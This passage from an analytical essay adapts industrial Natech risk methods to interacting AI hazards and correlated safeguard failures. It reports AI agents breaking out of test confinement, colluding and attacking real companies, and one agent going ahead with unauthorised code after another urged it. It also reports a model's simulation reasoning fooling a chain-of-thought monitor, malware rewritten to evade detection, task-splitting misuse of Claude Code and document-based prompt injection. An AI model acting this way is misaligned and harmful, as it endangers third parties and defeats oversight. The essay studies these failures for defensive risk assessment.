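The 0.3 and 0.2 are invented, and finding real values is the hardest part of the method. Misuri and colleagues say that earlier calculations of this kind left out safeguards and their possible failure, even though past accidents had repeatedly damaged them. They offer three ways to estimate how much a hazard weakens a safeguard.

For simple equipment in a clear situation, the analyst decides whether the safeguard works normally or not at all. For complicated equipment, the analyst draws a fault tree, which traces the safeguard's failure back to the faults that could cause it. The analyst then treats the parts that the hazard would disable as certain to fail and recalculates the probability that the safeguard fails.

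An expert survey covers everything in between. In *Development of a Comprehensive Framework for the Assessment of Technological Scenarios*, Misuri (2022) asked specialists how likely a flood or an earthquake was to disable each of 16 safeguards, and used the answers of the 38 respondents, out of 41, who had experience with safeguards. Respondents chose from seven phrases, which Misuri converted into numbers from 0 for "impossible" to 1 for "certain". Misuri then used the median answer as the value for each safeguard.

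Let φ be that median and P₀ the safeguard's ordinary probability of failure. The safeguard works only if it escapes both the hazard and any ordinary fault, so the new probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − φ)(1 − P₀).

A water curtain, for example, sprays water to hold back a cloud of gas. Its ordinary probability of failure is 0.043, and the experts' median estimate for an earthquake was 0.75, so the formula gives a combined failure probability of 1 − 0.25 × 0.957 ≈ 0.76.

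The case study needed values for three safeguards. Misuri and colleagues used fault trees for the foam system and the water curtain, and the survey for the catch basin, a walled area around a tank that holds spilled liquid. The survey also covered foam systems and water curtains, so it is possible to compare the two methods:

| Safeguard | Normal probability of failure | After the earthquake, from a fault tree | After the earthquake, from the survey |
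|---|---|---|---|
| Foam system | 0.005 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Water curtain | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Catch basin | 0.001 | Not calculated | 0.50 |

The fault trees give a failure probability twice the survey's for the foam system, and about a fifth of the survey's for the water curtain. Some of the difference may be because the survey was about a "plausible" earthquake, while the fault trees are for one of 0.5 g.

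The fault trees also depend on judgement. Misuri and colleagues assume that the earthquake cuts off the grid, as earthquakes often do, and that rubble keeps operators from reaching damaged equipment. The foam system is then certain to fail, because its electric pumps stop and nobody can close off leaking pipes. The water curtain has a low figure because it can still run on back-up power, but this assumes that the back-up supply survives, which it did not at Crosby.

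A shared back-up supply would also make the curtains fail together. If all three pressurised vessels leak and each curtain fails independently with probability 0.144, the chance of losing all three curtains is 0.144³, or about 0.3%. If a single generator served all three and its failure accounted for most of the 0.144, the chance would be closer to 14%.

### How much the case-study results change

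The worst outcome for a gasoline tank is a fire that the foam system does not control and the catch basin does not contain. Normally, the foam system fails to start or fails to put out the fire about 5.1% of the time, and the basin fails 0.1% of the time, so both fail about 0.005% of the time. After the earthquake, the foam system is certain to fail and the basin fails half the time, so both fail half the time. The frequency of this kind of fire rises almost 10,000-fold, from 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

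Misuri and colleagues report that companies in some European Union countries can leave accidents with a frequency below 10⁻⁸ a year out of their safety reports. The fire's frequency is well below that limit if the safeguards work, but hundreds of times above it if they are damaged. Screening that assumed intact safeguards would therefore have excluded the fire.

The total risk changes much less. Misuri and colleagues calculated it with the safeguards intact, damaged and absent. Damage to the safeguards raised the expected number of deaths per year by a factor of only 1.3, and an index that gives more weight to accidents with many deaths by a factor of 1.9. An extremely rare outcome can become 10,000 times as frequent and still add little to a total that includes more common accidents. Unmitigated ammonia clouds, for instance, became only 3.3 times as frequent, but they were already far more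 common.

The average also hides differences across the site, where individual risk rose more than tenfold in some parts. The damaged safeguards still helped, since removing them entirely would have raised expected deaths by another factor of 2.5.

Leaving out the earthquake would be a larger error. Even with intact safeguards, including it raised expected deaths more than a hundredfold over ordinary accidents alone. An analyst short of time should probably add the natural hazard first, then look for rare but severe outcomes that only the safeguards keep in check.

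### When the fire spreads to the next tank

The figures so far cover only the units that the earthquake itself breaks. A burning tank can also heat neighbouring units until they fail, which engineers call escalation or a domino effect. Whether this happens depends on how much heat reaches the neighbouring unit, how long that unit can withstand it, which of its safeguards still work, and how soon fire crews control the fire.

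Misuri calculated this for a burning gasoline tank next to a crude oil tank and a pressurised vessel of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). The table gives the probability of escalation once the fire has started. In the case with intact safeguards, the fire has an ordinary internal cause.

| | Safeguards intact | After a flood | After an earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG vessel fails | 0.014% | 4.2% | 11% |
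| LPG vessel fails and no safeguard works | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crude oil tank fails | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Crude oil tank fails and no safeguard works | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

Misuri emphasises the cases in which no safeguard works. After an earthquake, these become thousands of times as likely for the LPG vessel and about ten times as likely for the crude oil tank. The overall chance of failure matters more to anyone nearby. It rises about 760-fold for the LPG vessel but does not change for the crude oil tank, because Misuri's event tree assumes that the tank's foam system only limits the consequences of a failure and does not make one less likely.

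The earthquake also makes the initial fire more likely. Ordinary faults start such a fire about 2.5 times in a million years, compared with 310 times for the earthquake. With both effects combined, the LPG vessel fails about once in 30,000 years, instead of once in almost three billion.

Most of the increase for the LPG vessel depends on one value estimated by experts, the chance that its fireproof coating fails to protect it after an earthquake. Normally that chance is 0.1%. The experts' median estimate after an earthquake was about 25%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 15% to 44%. That range would put the vessel's own chance of failing between about 6% and 19%. Even 6% is hundreds of times the vessel's normal chance of failing.

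The result could also be too low, because Misuri kept the chance that outside fire crews fail to respond at 10% in all conditions. But in the same study, the estimated time crews need to control a fire near the LPG vessel rises from 65 minutes to as much as 400 in a natural disaster.

### How far to trust the numbers

Fragility data are scarce, and the choice of model can change which hazard looks most dangerous. Sorichetti, Misuri and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-risk Approach to the QRA of Natech Scenarios*, compared earthquakes, floods and lightning at a site with two gasoline tanks and two propane vessels. Their flood model gave the propane vessels a failure probability of 1, so jets of burning propane were about ten times as frequent in floods as in earthquakes. Lightning accounted for 54% of the expected deaths that natural hazards added, and floods for 41%. When they gave more weight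 to accidents with many deaths, floods ranked above lightning. A less pessimistic model of the propane vessels could put lightning first again.

Krausmann and colleagues acknowledge that the damage models need more work and validation, but they argue that simplified models are good enough because the aim is to estimate risk across a site, not to design a tank.

The expert survey is easier to criticise because its scale turned the answer "uncertain" into a probability of 0.25, although someone who chose it may have meant that they did not know. The experts also disagreed. For sprinklers and water curtains in a flood, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.175 to 0.75. Misuri replies that specifying the hazard's strength would have made the answers less widely applicable, that medians limit the influence of extreme answers, and that the values are only a starting point that analysts should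 adjust to their own site. This is a fair defence of the survey as a first attempt, but it also means the values need replacing before anyone relies on them for a particular plant.

The assumed chance of ignition may be a bigger source of error than either. The 2023 case study implies, based on past accidents, that about 6% of ruptured gasoline tanks catch fire or explode. Misuri's escalation study assumes that 90% of releases ignite, a rate about 16 times as high. With the lower figure, the earthquake would cause the LPG vessel to fail about once in 480,000 years instead of once in 30,000.

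Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared predicted losses from nuclear accidents with the historical record and found the predictions significantly too low. They argue that cascading failures in connected systems are difficult to model even in the best analyses. They still recommend continuing to improve the models and testing them against accidents and near misses.

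Comparisons between two versions of a calculation are more reliable than the totals, because errors common to both cancel out. The 10,000-fold increase in uncontained fires depends only on the safeguards, since both versions use the same figures for how often earthquakes happen, how easily tanks break and how often gasoline ignites. If the experts and the fault tree were both too pessimistic, and the earthquake stops the foam system from starting only half the time and breaches the catch basin only one time in ten, uncontained fires would still be about 1,000 times as frequent as with intact safeguards.

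## An interaction matrix for misalignment, misuse and conflict

Engineers can estimate what an earthquake does to a foam system because they have records of earthquakes, burst tanks and failed pumps. No comparable records exist for misalignment, misuse and conflict. An analyst of compound AI failures therefore has to ask first whether each of these hazards affects the others, and in which direction.

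A matrix of three hazards has six cells off the diagonal, each showing how the row hazard affects the column hazard. The entries below illustrate the method and are not established results.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | – | An AI system weakens defences or withholds warnings, so attackers succeed more often. *Amplification; argued* | A rival state takes an AI system's unintended action for a deliberate attack. *Triggering or amplification; argued* |
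| Misuse | An attacker plants data or instructions that turn someone else's AI system against its users. *Triggering; argued* | – | A state blames a rival for an AI-assisted attack and retaliates. *Triggering or amplification; argued* |
| Conflict | Rivalry leads developers to cut testing or drop safeguards. *Amplification; partly documented* | States use AI against their enemies' networks. *Triggering or amplification; documented* | – |

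An interaction is "documented" if someone has recorded it in the real world and "argued" if the case for it rests on reasoning. A middle grade, "experimental", would suit one that researchers have produced in a test. The grades reflect only the evidence discussed below, so a thorough search could raise some of them.

### How conflict leads to misuse

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, detected attackers using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

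Human operators chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and passed these to several copies of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Claude carried out the tasks because each looked harmless on its own and it could not see the whole plan. The safeguards could miss harm that came from combining tasks, just as an analysis that takes hazards one at a time can miss the interactions between them.

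Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, faster than people could have typed them.

These figures are Anthropic's own account of how people abused its product. The company could see only what the attackers did with Claude, and its report does not explain how it traced them to the Chinese state. The campaign is also evidence about rivalry between states, which is milder than armed conflict or an acute crisis.

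A later case fits the cell better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. They scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. When security products detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection.

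The targets suggest that the war in Ukraine shaped the operation but do not prove that the war caused it. The same hackers took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, which has no obvious link to the war, and states also spy on each other in peacetime. Amplification is therefore the safer label for this case. The same report covers cases tied to China, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), but a link to a country does not show that conflict was the motive.

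### How rivalry weakens safeguards against misalignment

The border crisis that ended the power company's evening reviews is a hypothetical example. In a real case, rivalry between companies, rather than countries, weakened a safeguard.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how the company manages the risks of increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Whether the company pauses now depends partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions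 to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

GovAI summarises Anthropic's reasoning as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible companies could take the lead. By this argument, dropping the pledge could reduce the total risk. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

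It is also unclear how much protection the pledge gave. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change, notes that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The pledge was therefore least dependable in a race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, just as the back-up generators at Crosby were no help in a flood. Anthropic lists four further versions by 8 July 2026, so the rules may change again.

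This evidence supports only half of the cell. Competition led a company to drop a safeguard, but nobody has shown that its models became more misaligned as a result, or that war would have the same effect as commercial rivalry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cites game-theory models and experiments on how competition affects the choice between safer and less safe development, and adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can instead favor safer development. An army, for example, has good reason to test a system thoroughly if its soldiers' lives will depend on it.

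### What an attack does to AI systems and to states

Misuse can cause misalignment in a system that was behaving properly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces an example in which an attacker adds a document containing hidden instructions to the store where an AI system looks up answers. When the system retrieves that document while answering an ordinary question, it follows the instructions and forwards private data to someone who should not have it.

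Neither the developers nor the users intended this, so it counts as misalignment in the broad sense used here. A narrower definition would require the system's own aims to have changed, and then only deeper tampering, such as corrupting its training data, would belong in the cell. An analyst can easily test the document attack by planting such documents in a copy of the system and counting how often it follows their instructions.

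Misuse could lead to conflict if a government blames the wrong attacker. Anthropic reports that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign that a state was behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. One of its cases involved a politically motivated hacker using stolen access keys. If someone like that shut down a power grid during a border crisis, the government might blame its rival and retaliate.

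The 2025 campaign gives some grounds for doubt. It reached government agencies, and Anthropic publicly blamed a state, but no war followed. Governments generally tolerate espionage, so this cell probably matters more for destructive attacks, or for attacks that come when two states are already close to war.

### When an AI system does something nobody intended

As in the power company's case, misalignment can help an attacker who knows nothing about it.

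The only documented evidence for this cell suggests the opposite. During the 2025 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

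Whether such errors count as misalignment is debatable. Neither Anthropic nor the attackers wanted false results, so the behaviour was unintended. But Wisakanto and colleagues would probably class it as an "incompetence-based" hazard, in which a system seems to try to do what people want and fails. Either way, defenders should not rely on these errors, because developers want to stop their models from making things up. They want this for the sake of honest users, but any success will help attackers too.

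Misalignment could also start or worsen a conflict. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that other states can mistake military errors for deliberate actions, and that some automation may leave leaders less time to check what happened. Suppose a navy tells an AI system to keep a foreign submarine in sight, and the system steers a drone into the other country's waters to do so. Nobody ordered an incursion, but the other country cannot see the system's instructions. An apology might settle the matter in peacetime, but the same mistake could start a battle during a crisis. A matrix of pairs cannot show how existing tension acts as a catalyst.

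### What would change the entries

Each entry should be open to correction. For each interaction, the next table gives an observation that would count against it and a way the first hazard could reduce the second.

| Interaction | What would count against it | How it could reduce risk instead |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict → misuse | State-linked groups misuse AI no more often after a crisis begins, and keep the same targets | Hostile governments restrict each other's access to advanced AI |
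| Conflict → misalignment | Developers test for as long under pressure as at other times, or models released in haste misbehave no more often | Armed forces insist on more testing |
| Misuse → misalignment | AI systems ignore planted instructions in realistic trials | An attack leads developers to tighten access and monitoring, which also catches unintended behaviour |
| Misuse → conflict | Governments attacked in tense periods wait for firm evidence of who did it | A minor attack leads rivals to agree on rules |
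| Misalignment → misuse | Attackers do no better against organisations whose AI systems have known faults | The AI system gives attackers false results |
| Misalignment → conflict | Military staff in exercises reliably recognise AI errors in the time available | A shared scare leads rivals to cooperate |

An analyst who records only harmful links will always conclude that the hazards are worse together. The reductions could be large. Suppose that an early incident costs 10 units and leads to changes that halve the yearly chance of a disaster costing 5,000, from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, the changes would save about

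0.01 × 10 × 5,000 = 500 units,

or fifty times what the incident cost.

Something like this began after the 2025 campaign. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, expanded its detection of suspicious activity and improved its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. Yet by September 2026, according to Anthropic, the campaign's method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

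The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and it says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have used other models. The report does not show which explanation is right, because it describes selected cases and does not measure how often attacks happen.

### What published AI methods add

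Wisakanto and colleagues come closest to providing an interaction matrix. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the nuclear calculations, to AI. An assessor first breaks a system into four kinds of "aspects": its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (the access and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor then asks whether each pair of aspects could enable a new kind of harm, amplify an existing one or change its nature.

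The first two questions correspond roughly to triggering and amplification. But the pairs mostly combine properties of one AI system, such as a skill and a level of access, so a war would enter the analysis only as part of the surroundings or as a harm. The questions also cover only extra risk, so an assessor who followed them exactly would have nowhere to record that Claude's false results hindered the attackers.

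For groups of three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend cataloguing known and imagined threats, because there are too many combinations to work through. In one of their examples, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together allow sophisticated attack planning that would be impossible without all three.

Their way of handling uncertainty would help with the six cells. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the reasons for each choice. An analyst can't say whether a crisis makes a safeguard 20% or 30% more likely to fail, but may be able to judge whether the increase is closer to twofold or a hundredfold. The Natech examples suggest that errors of that size matter most.

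*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models six risks separately, tracing each from a hazard through an event to its consequences. They include cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over an AI system and geopolitical risk. In the geopolitical pathway, a race to develop AI raises tension between states until some event, which could be almost anything, starts a war. These risks can serve as the rows and columns of an interaction matrix, but the paper fills in few of the cells. It fills one indirectly by listing more international conflict among the consequences of a cyberattack. Chin acknowledges that real risks combine, and gives the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian government using AI to attack another country's autonomous weapons. The paper does not model how the pathways interact or assign probabilities to them.

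Sienicki and Sienicki do combine pathways, at least on paper:

ρ_cat = Φ(ρ_auto, ρ_misuse, ρ_org, ρ_comp).

The four scores in brackets stand for autonomous misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive pressure. Φ is a placeholder for a function that would combine them into one score for catastrophe. The paper gives no formula for Φ and no numbers for the scores, and it warns against reading the scores as probabilities. Military escalation appears elsewhere in the paper but has no score.

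The formula is still useful because all four scores depend on the AI system's capability, its access to the outside world and the weakness of the safeguards. A crisis that weakens the safeguards could therefore be a common cause that raises all four scores at once, even if Φ only added them up. Similarly, restricting what an AI system can reach could lower all four.

### Whether interacting harms exceed their sum

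The fullest argument that AI harms will make one another worse comes from Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. The model makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms.
2. Their interactions will make the total much worse than the sum of the same harms in isolation.
3. The result will be severe enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

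The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth and power. Bales claims only that this future is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is likely.

He supports the second claim with a general mechanism instead of going through pairs. He argues that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others, and describes four ways this could happen. Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could exhaust the institutions that respond to them. Wealthy people could shield themselves from the damage and lose interest in preventing it. Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

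Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the expected total loss from several events is the sum of their expected separate losses, whether or not the events are independent. Harms that happen together therefore do not automatically add up to more than the separate harms. Suppose two incidents each have a 10% chance of happening in a year, and each causes a loss of 100 units. The expected total loss is 20 units a year whether they never coincide (0.2 × 100) or always do (0.1 × 200).

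The answer changes if the same specialists have to handle both. Suppose that each incident costs 250 when the other is happening too. If they are independent, exactly one happens in 18% of years and both happen in 1%, so the expected loss is

0.18 × 100 + 0.01 × 500 = 23.

If the two harms always coincide, the total is 0.1 × 500 = 50. The total can therefore be far above the sum only if each harm makes the other more damaging and the two often coincide. The four mechanisms mainly support the first condition. The matrix is more relevant to the second, because two hazards coincide when one triggers the other.

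Exhaustion is the most convincing of the four mechanisms for misalignment, misuse and conflict. Bales cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which at its peaks left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. How much exhaustion matters depends on recovery time, as it did in the screening at Petten. Two emergencies compete for the same people if they are a week apart, but may not if they are five years apart. Bales replies in part that a series of disasters can wear down a society's resilience, which would lengthen the recovery.

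Disinformation could also make leaders distrust their sources, and they would then find it harder to tell an AI system's mistake from an attack. The argument about wealth is weaker here, because money can pay for a private hospital or a house in a gated community but gives much less protection against a war or a long power cut.

The choice of scenarios is a harder problem. Bales accepts in a footnote that harms can also offset one another, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. He sets this aside because he is interested in futures where things go badly wrong, and he expects harmful interactions to dominate in those. That is a reasonable way to explore how a catastrophe might unfold, but he also says he will assess the model by expected harm, which is an average over all possible futures, including those in which an early accident prevents a later one. He shows that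 harmful interactions are plausible, but not that they would outweigh helpful ones.

It also covers only some forms of misalignment. Bales counts harm from AI systems that competently pursue undesirable goals as a kind of accident, but he assumes that no AI agent will be insatiable and unbounded, like the hypothetical machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips. He drops his assumptions when he discusses catastrophe, and argues that an AI takeover is more plausible in a society already in polycrisis. By then, people might have given AI systems so much power that the systems would need little more to take over, and weakened institutions would struggle to notice the danger and agree on a response. He presents this as support for existing arguments that AI could take over, not as a new argument.

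His case for interaction therefore applies best to misuse and to AI systems with limited aims. An agent of the kind he excludes might wait for a war and act while the defenders were busy, but his account of overstretched institutions does not cover deliberate timing. He also does not include conflict among the harms he starts from. He treats war mainly as something a weakened society would be less able to avoid or survive, so the two cells in which conflict comes first, which have the best evidence in the matrix, are largely outside his model.

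## Estimating how AI safeguards could fail together

A war could do the most harm where several AI safeguards rely on the same people or equipment. At Fukushima Daiichi, engineers could have found such a weakness by asking which generators and switchgear one flood would reach. Analysts of compound AI failures can likewise ask which safeguards a war or a large misuse campaign would weaken at the same time.

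### What the safeguards share

Six kinds of safeguard matter most:

- Alignment training teaches a model to act as its developers and users intend.
- Misuse filters block dangerous requests and answers.
- Monitoring looks for harmful behaviour in a model's actions and in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.
- Security keeps models inside the systems they may use, and keeps intruders out.
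- Outside evaluation lets people who do not work for the developer test its models.
- Incident response investigates alarms and, if necessary, stops a system.

The next table groups them by what they have in common. The effects of war and misuse are plausible guesses, not recorded events.

| Shared dependency | Safeguards that rely on it | Possible effect of a war | Possible effect of a misuse campaign |
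|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | All six, especially security, monitoring and incident response | Governments recruit them for cyber defence | Investigations take up their time |
| AI models that check other AI models | Misuse filters, monitoring, security testing, outside evaluation, incident response | Attacks on power supplies or data centres stop them | Too many alerts arrive at once |
| Suppliers of computing, software and tests | Security, outside evaluation, and anything that runs on rented computers | Sanctions or cyberattacks cut off a supplier | A breach at one supplier exposes several developers |
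| People who can order a stop | Monitoring, outside evaluation, incident response | A government wants the system to keep running | Decisions wait for the same few managers |

A war would probably weaken alignment training more slowly than the other safeguards, because a finished model keeps what it has learned even if half the staff leave. Outside evaluation may be the most vulnerable, since it relies on all four.

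The second row is easy to overlook. OpenAI uses its own models to search its research systems for weaknesses. When Anthropic looked for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet during tests, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, too many for any human team to read, and Claude reviewed them. But if similar models have the same blind spot, a second check may miss what the first missed.

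### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

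OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company did not give the test the same safeguards as its products. OpenAI left out the misuse filters because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The test also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that customers' versions have, and the chain-of-thought monitors that the company already used elsewhere. Apart from the models' own training, safety depended almost entirely on keeping the agents confined.

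A single internal service undermined the agents' separation both from one another and from the outside world. It supplied them with software packages, and many workloads used the same login for it. The agents used the service to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

People could still have stopped the test. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to the same type of test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. When the package service broke down in early July, the leaders handling the problem did not realise how much the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

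Most of the activity by the 700 attacking agents came from copies of one experimental model, which had the same training and faced the same obstacle, so it would be wrong to count them as 700 separate failures of alignment training. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. But copies of a model don't always behave alike, and some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

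Outside evaluation was not fully independent either. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, supplied the transcripts, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the analysis. METR stands by its conclusions and says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. It also acknowledges that some of its editorial decisions considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's incidents, so the same small organisation is now examining two of the largest developers.

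### One contractor and three developers

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three involved tests by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the cyber abilities of AI models. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a test that Irregular had also built.

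Meta and Google had similar incidents:

| Developer | Whose systems the models entered | Who built or ran the test | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and others in the fourth case | Irregular | Anthropic |
| Meta | One company | Irregular | Meta, in a statement to reporters |
| Google | Three companies | Irregular | Google |
| OpenAI (July attack) | Hugging Face, and to a limited extent other services | OpenAI | OpenAI |

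Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular's spokesperson said the problem in Google's case was the same one that had affected other AI companies, and that Irregular had since fixed all known issues.

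ETV Bharat also lists OpenAI among the developers with incidents linked to Irregular. OpenAI's incidents linked to Irregular are easy to confuse with the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described other incidents, involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, as separate.

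The three developers who hired Irregular were less independent of one another than they looked, because a fault at that one contractor affected all three. Each may have thought it had an outside check on its models. The earliest known case was in January, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July. The shared contractor also helped spread the warning. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular informed all the affected developers within days. The public found out later. Google's incidents took place in May, and it decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

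#### How a misaligned model misled its monitor

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been misaligned. They tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to cause harm to finish a task. In the most worrying case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. It repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation.

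Anthropic then checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably detect this sort of behaviour, and the misuse filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents. The filters that stop dangerous actions in its programming assistant would have blocked two. A newer kind of monitor, which reads a model's chain of thought afterwards, caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the attack was only a simulation.

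This is the clearest sign in any of these incidents that one safeguard's failure can cause another's. The monitor is meant to catch failures of alignment training, but the flaw in the model's reasoning also misled the monitor. The live monitors and the misuse filters did not have this weakness, so they would still have given Anthropic some protection if it had switched them on.

### Peacetime tests with safeguards switched off

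These incidents took place in peacetime, at companies that could stop their tests and reassign staff to investigate, and none combined misalignment with deliberate misuse of the models. They show that safeguards share weaknesses, but not how much worse a crisis would make those weaknesses.

They also reveal little about how often working safeguards fail, because many of the safeguards were off or misconfigured. If a building catches fire while its sprinklers are off for maintenance, the fire may be evidence of a bad maintenance rule, but not of unreliable sprinklers. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the decision to measure a model's full ability removed several safeguards at once. A government at war might want a model without misuse filters for its own cyber operations, so some of the same safeguards could be missing outside a test.

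The incidents do not give a usable failure rate either. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts and raised the total to seven, or one in 69 million. The important rate is how often a model attacks real systems once it has a way to reach them, and neither figure measures that.

Anthropic came closer by recreating the conditions in a simulation with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Alignment training that seems to fail once in thousands of runs can therefore fail most of the time under a particular kind of stress, just as generators that almost always start can all fail in a flood. But Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings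 were simulated, which this time was true.

According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the occasions on which nothing went wrong, and much of that information belongs to the developers. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Such rules could make the information easier to obtain, and would add a check that developers and their contractors do not control.

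### Three safeguards and a range of answers

Suppose that a dangerous event occurs and that any one of three safeguards can stop it: a misuse filter, a monitor and an incident response team. Each fails with a probability of 0.1. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If three AI safeguards each have a 0.1 chance of failing and always fail together, the chance that all three fail is also 0.1. It cannot be higher, because all three can't fail more often than any one of them does.

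It could be lower than 0.001 if one failure made the others less likely, for instance because a broken filter put the response team on alert. A cautious analyst would not count on this without evidence. That leaves a range from one in 1,000 to one in ten, and a modest connection between the safeguards is enough to move the answer a long way up:

| How the failures are connected | Chance that all three fail |
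|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.001 |
| A crisis, present 5% of the time, raises each failure probability from 0.07 to 0.67 | 0.015 |
| A fifth of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that disables all three | 0.02 |
| They always fail together | 0.1 |

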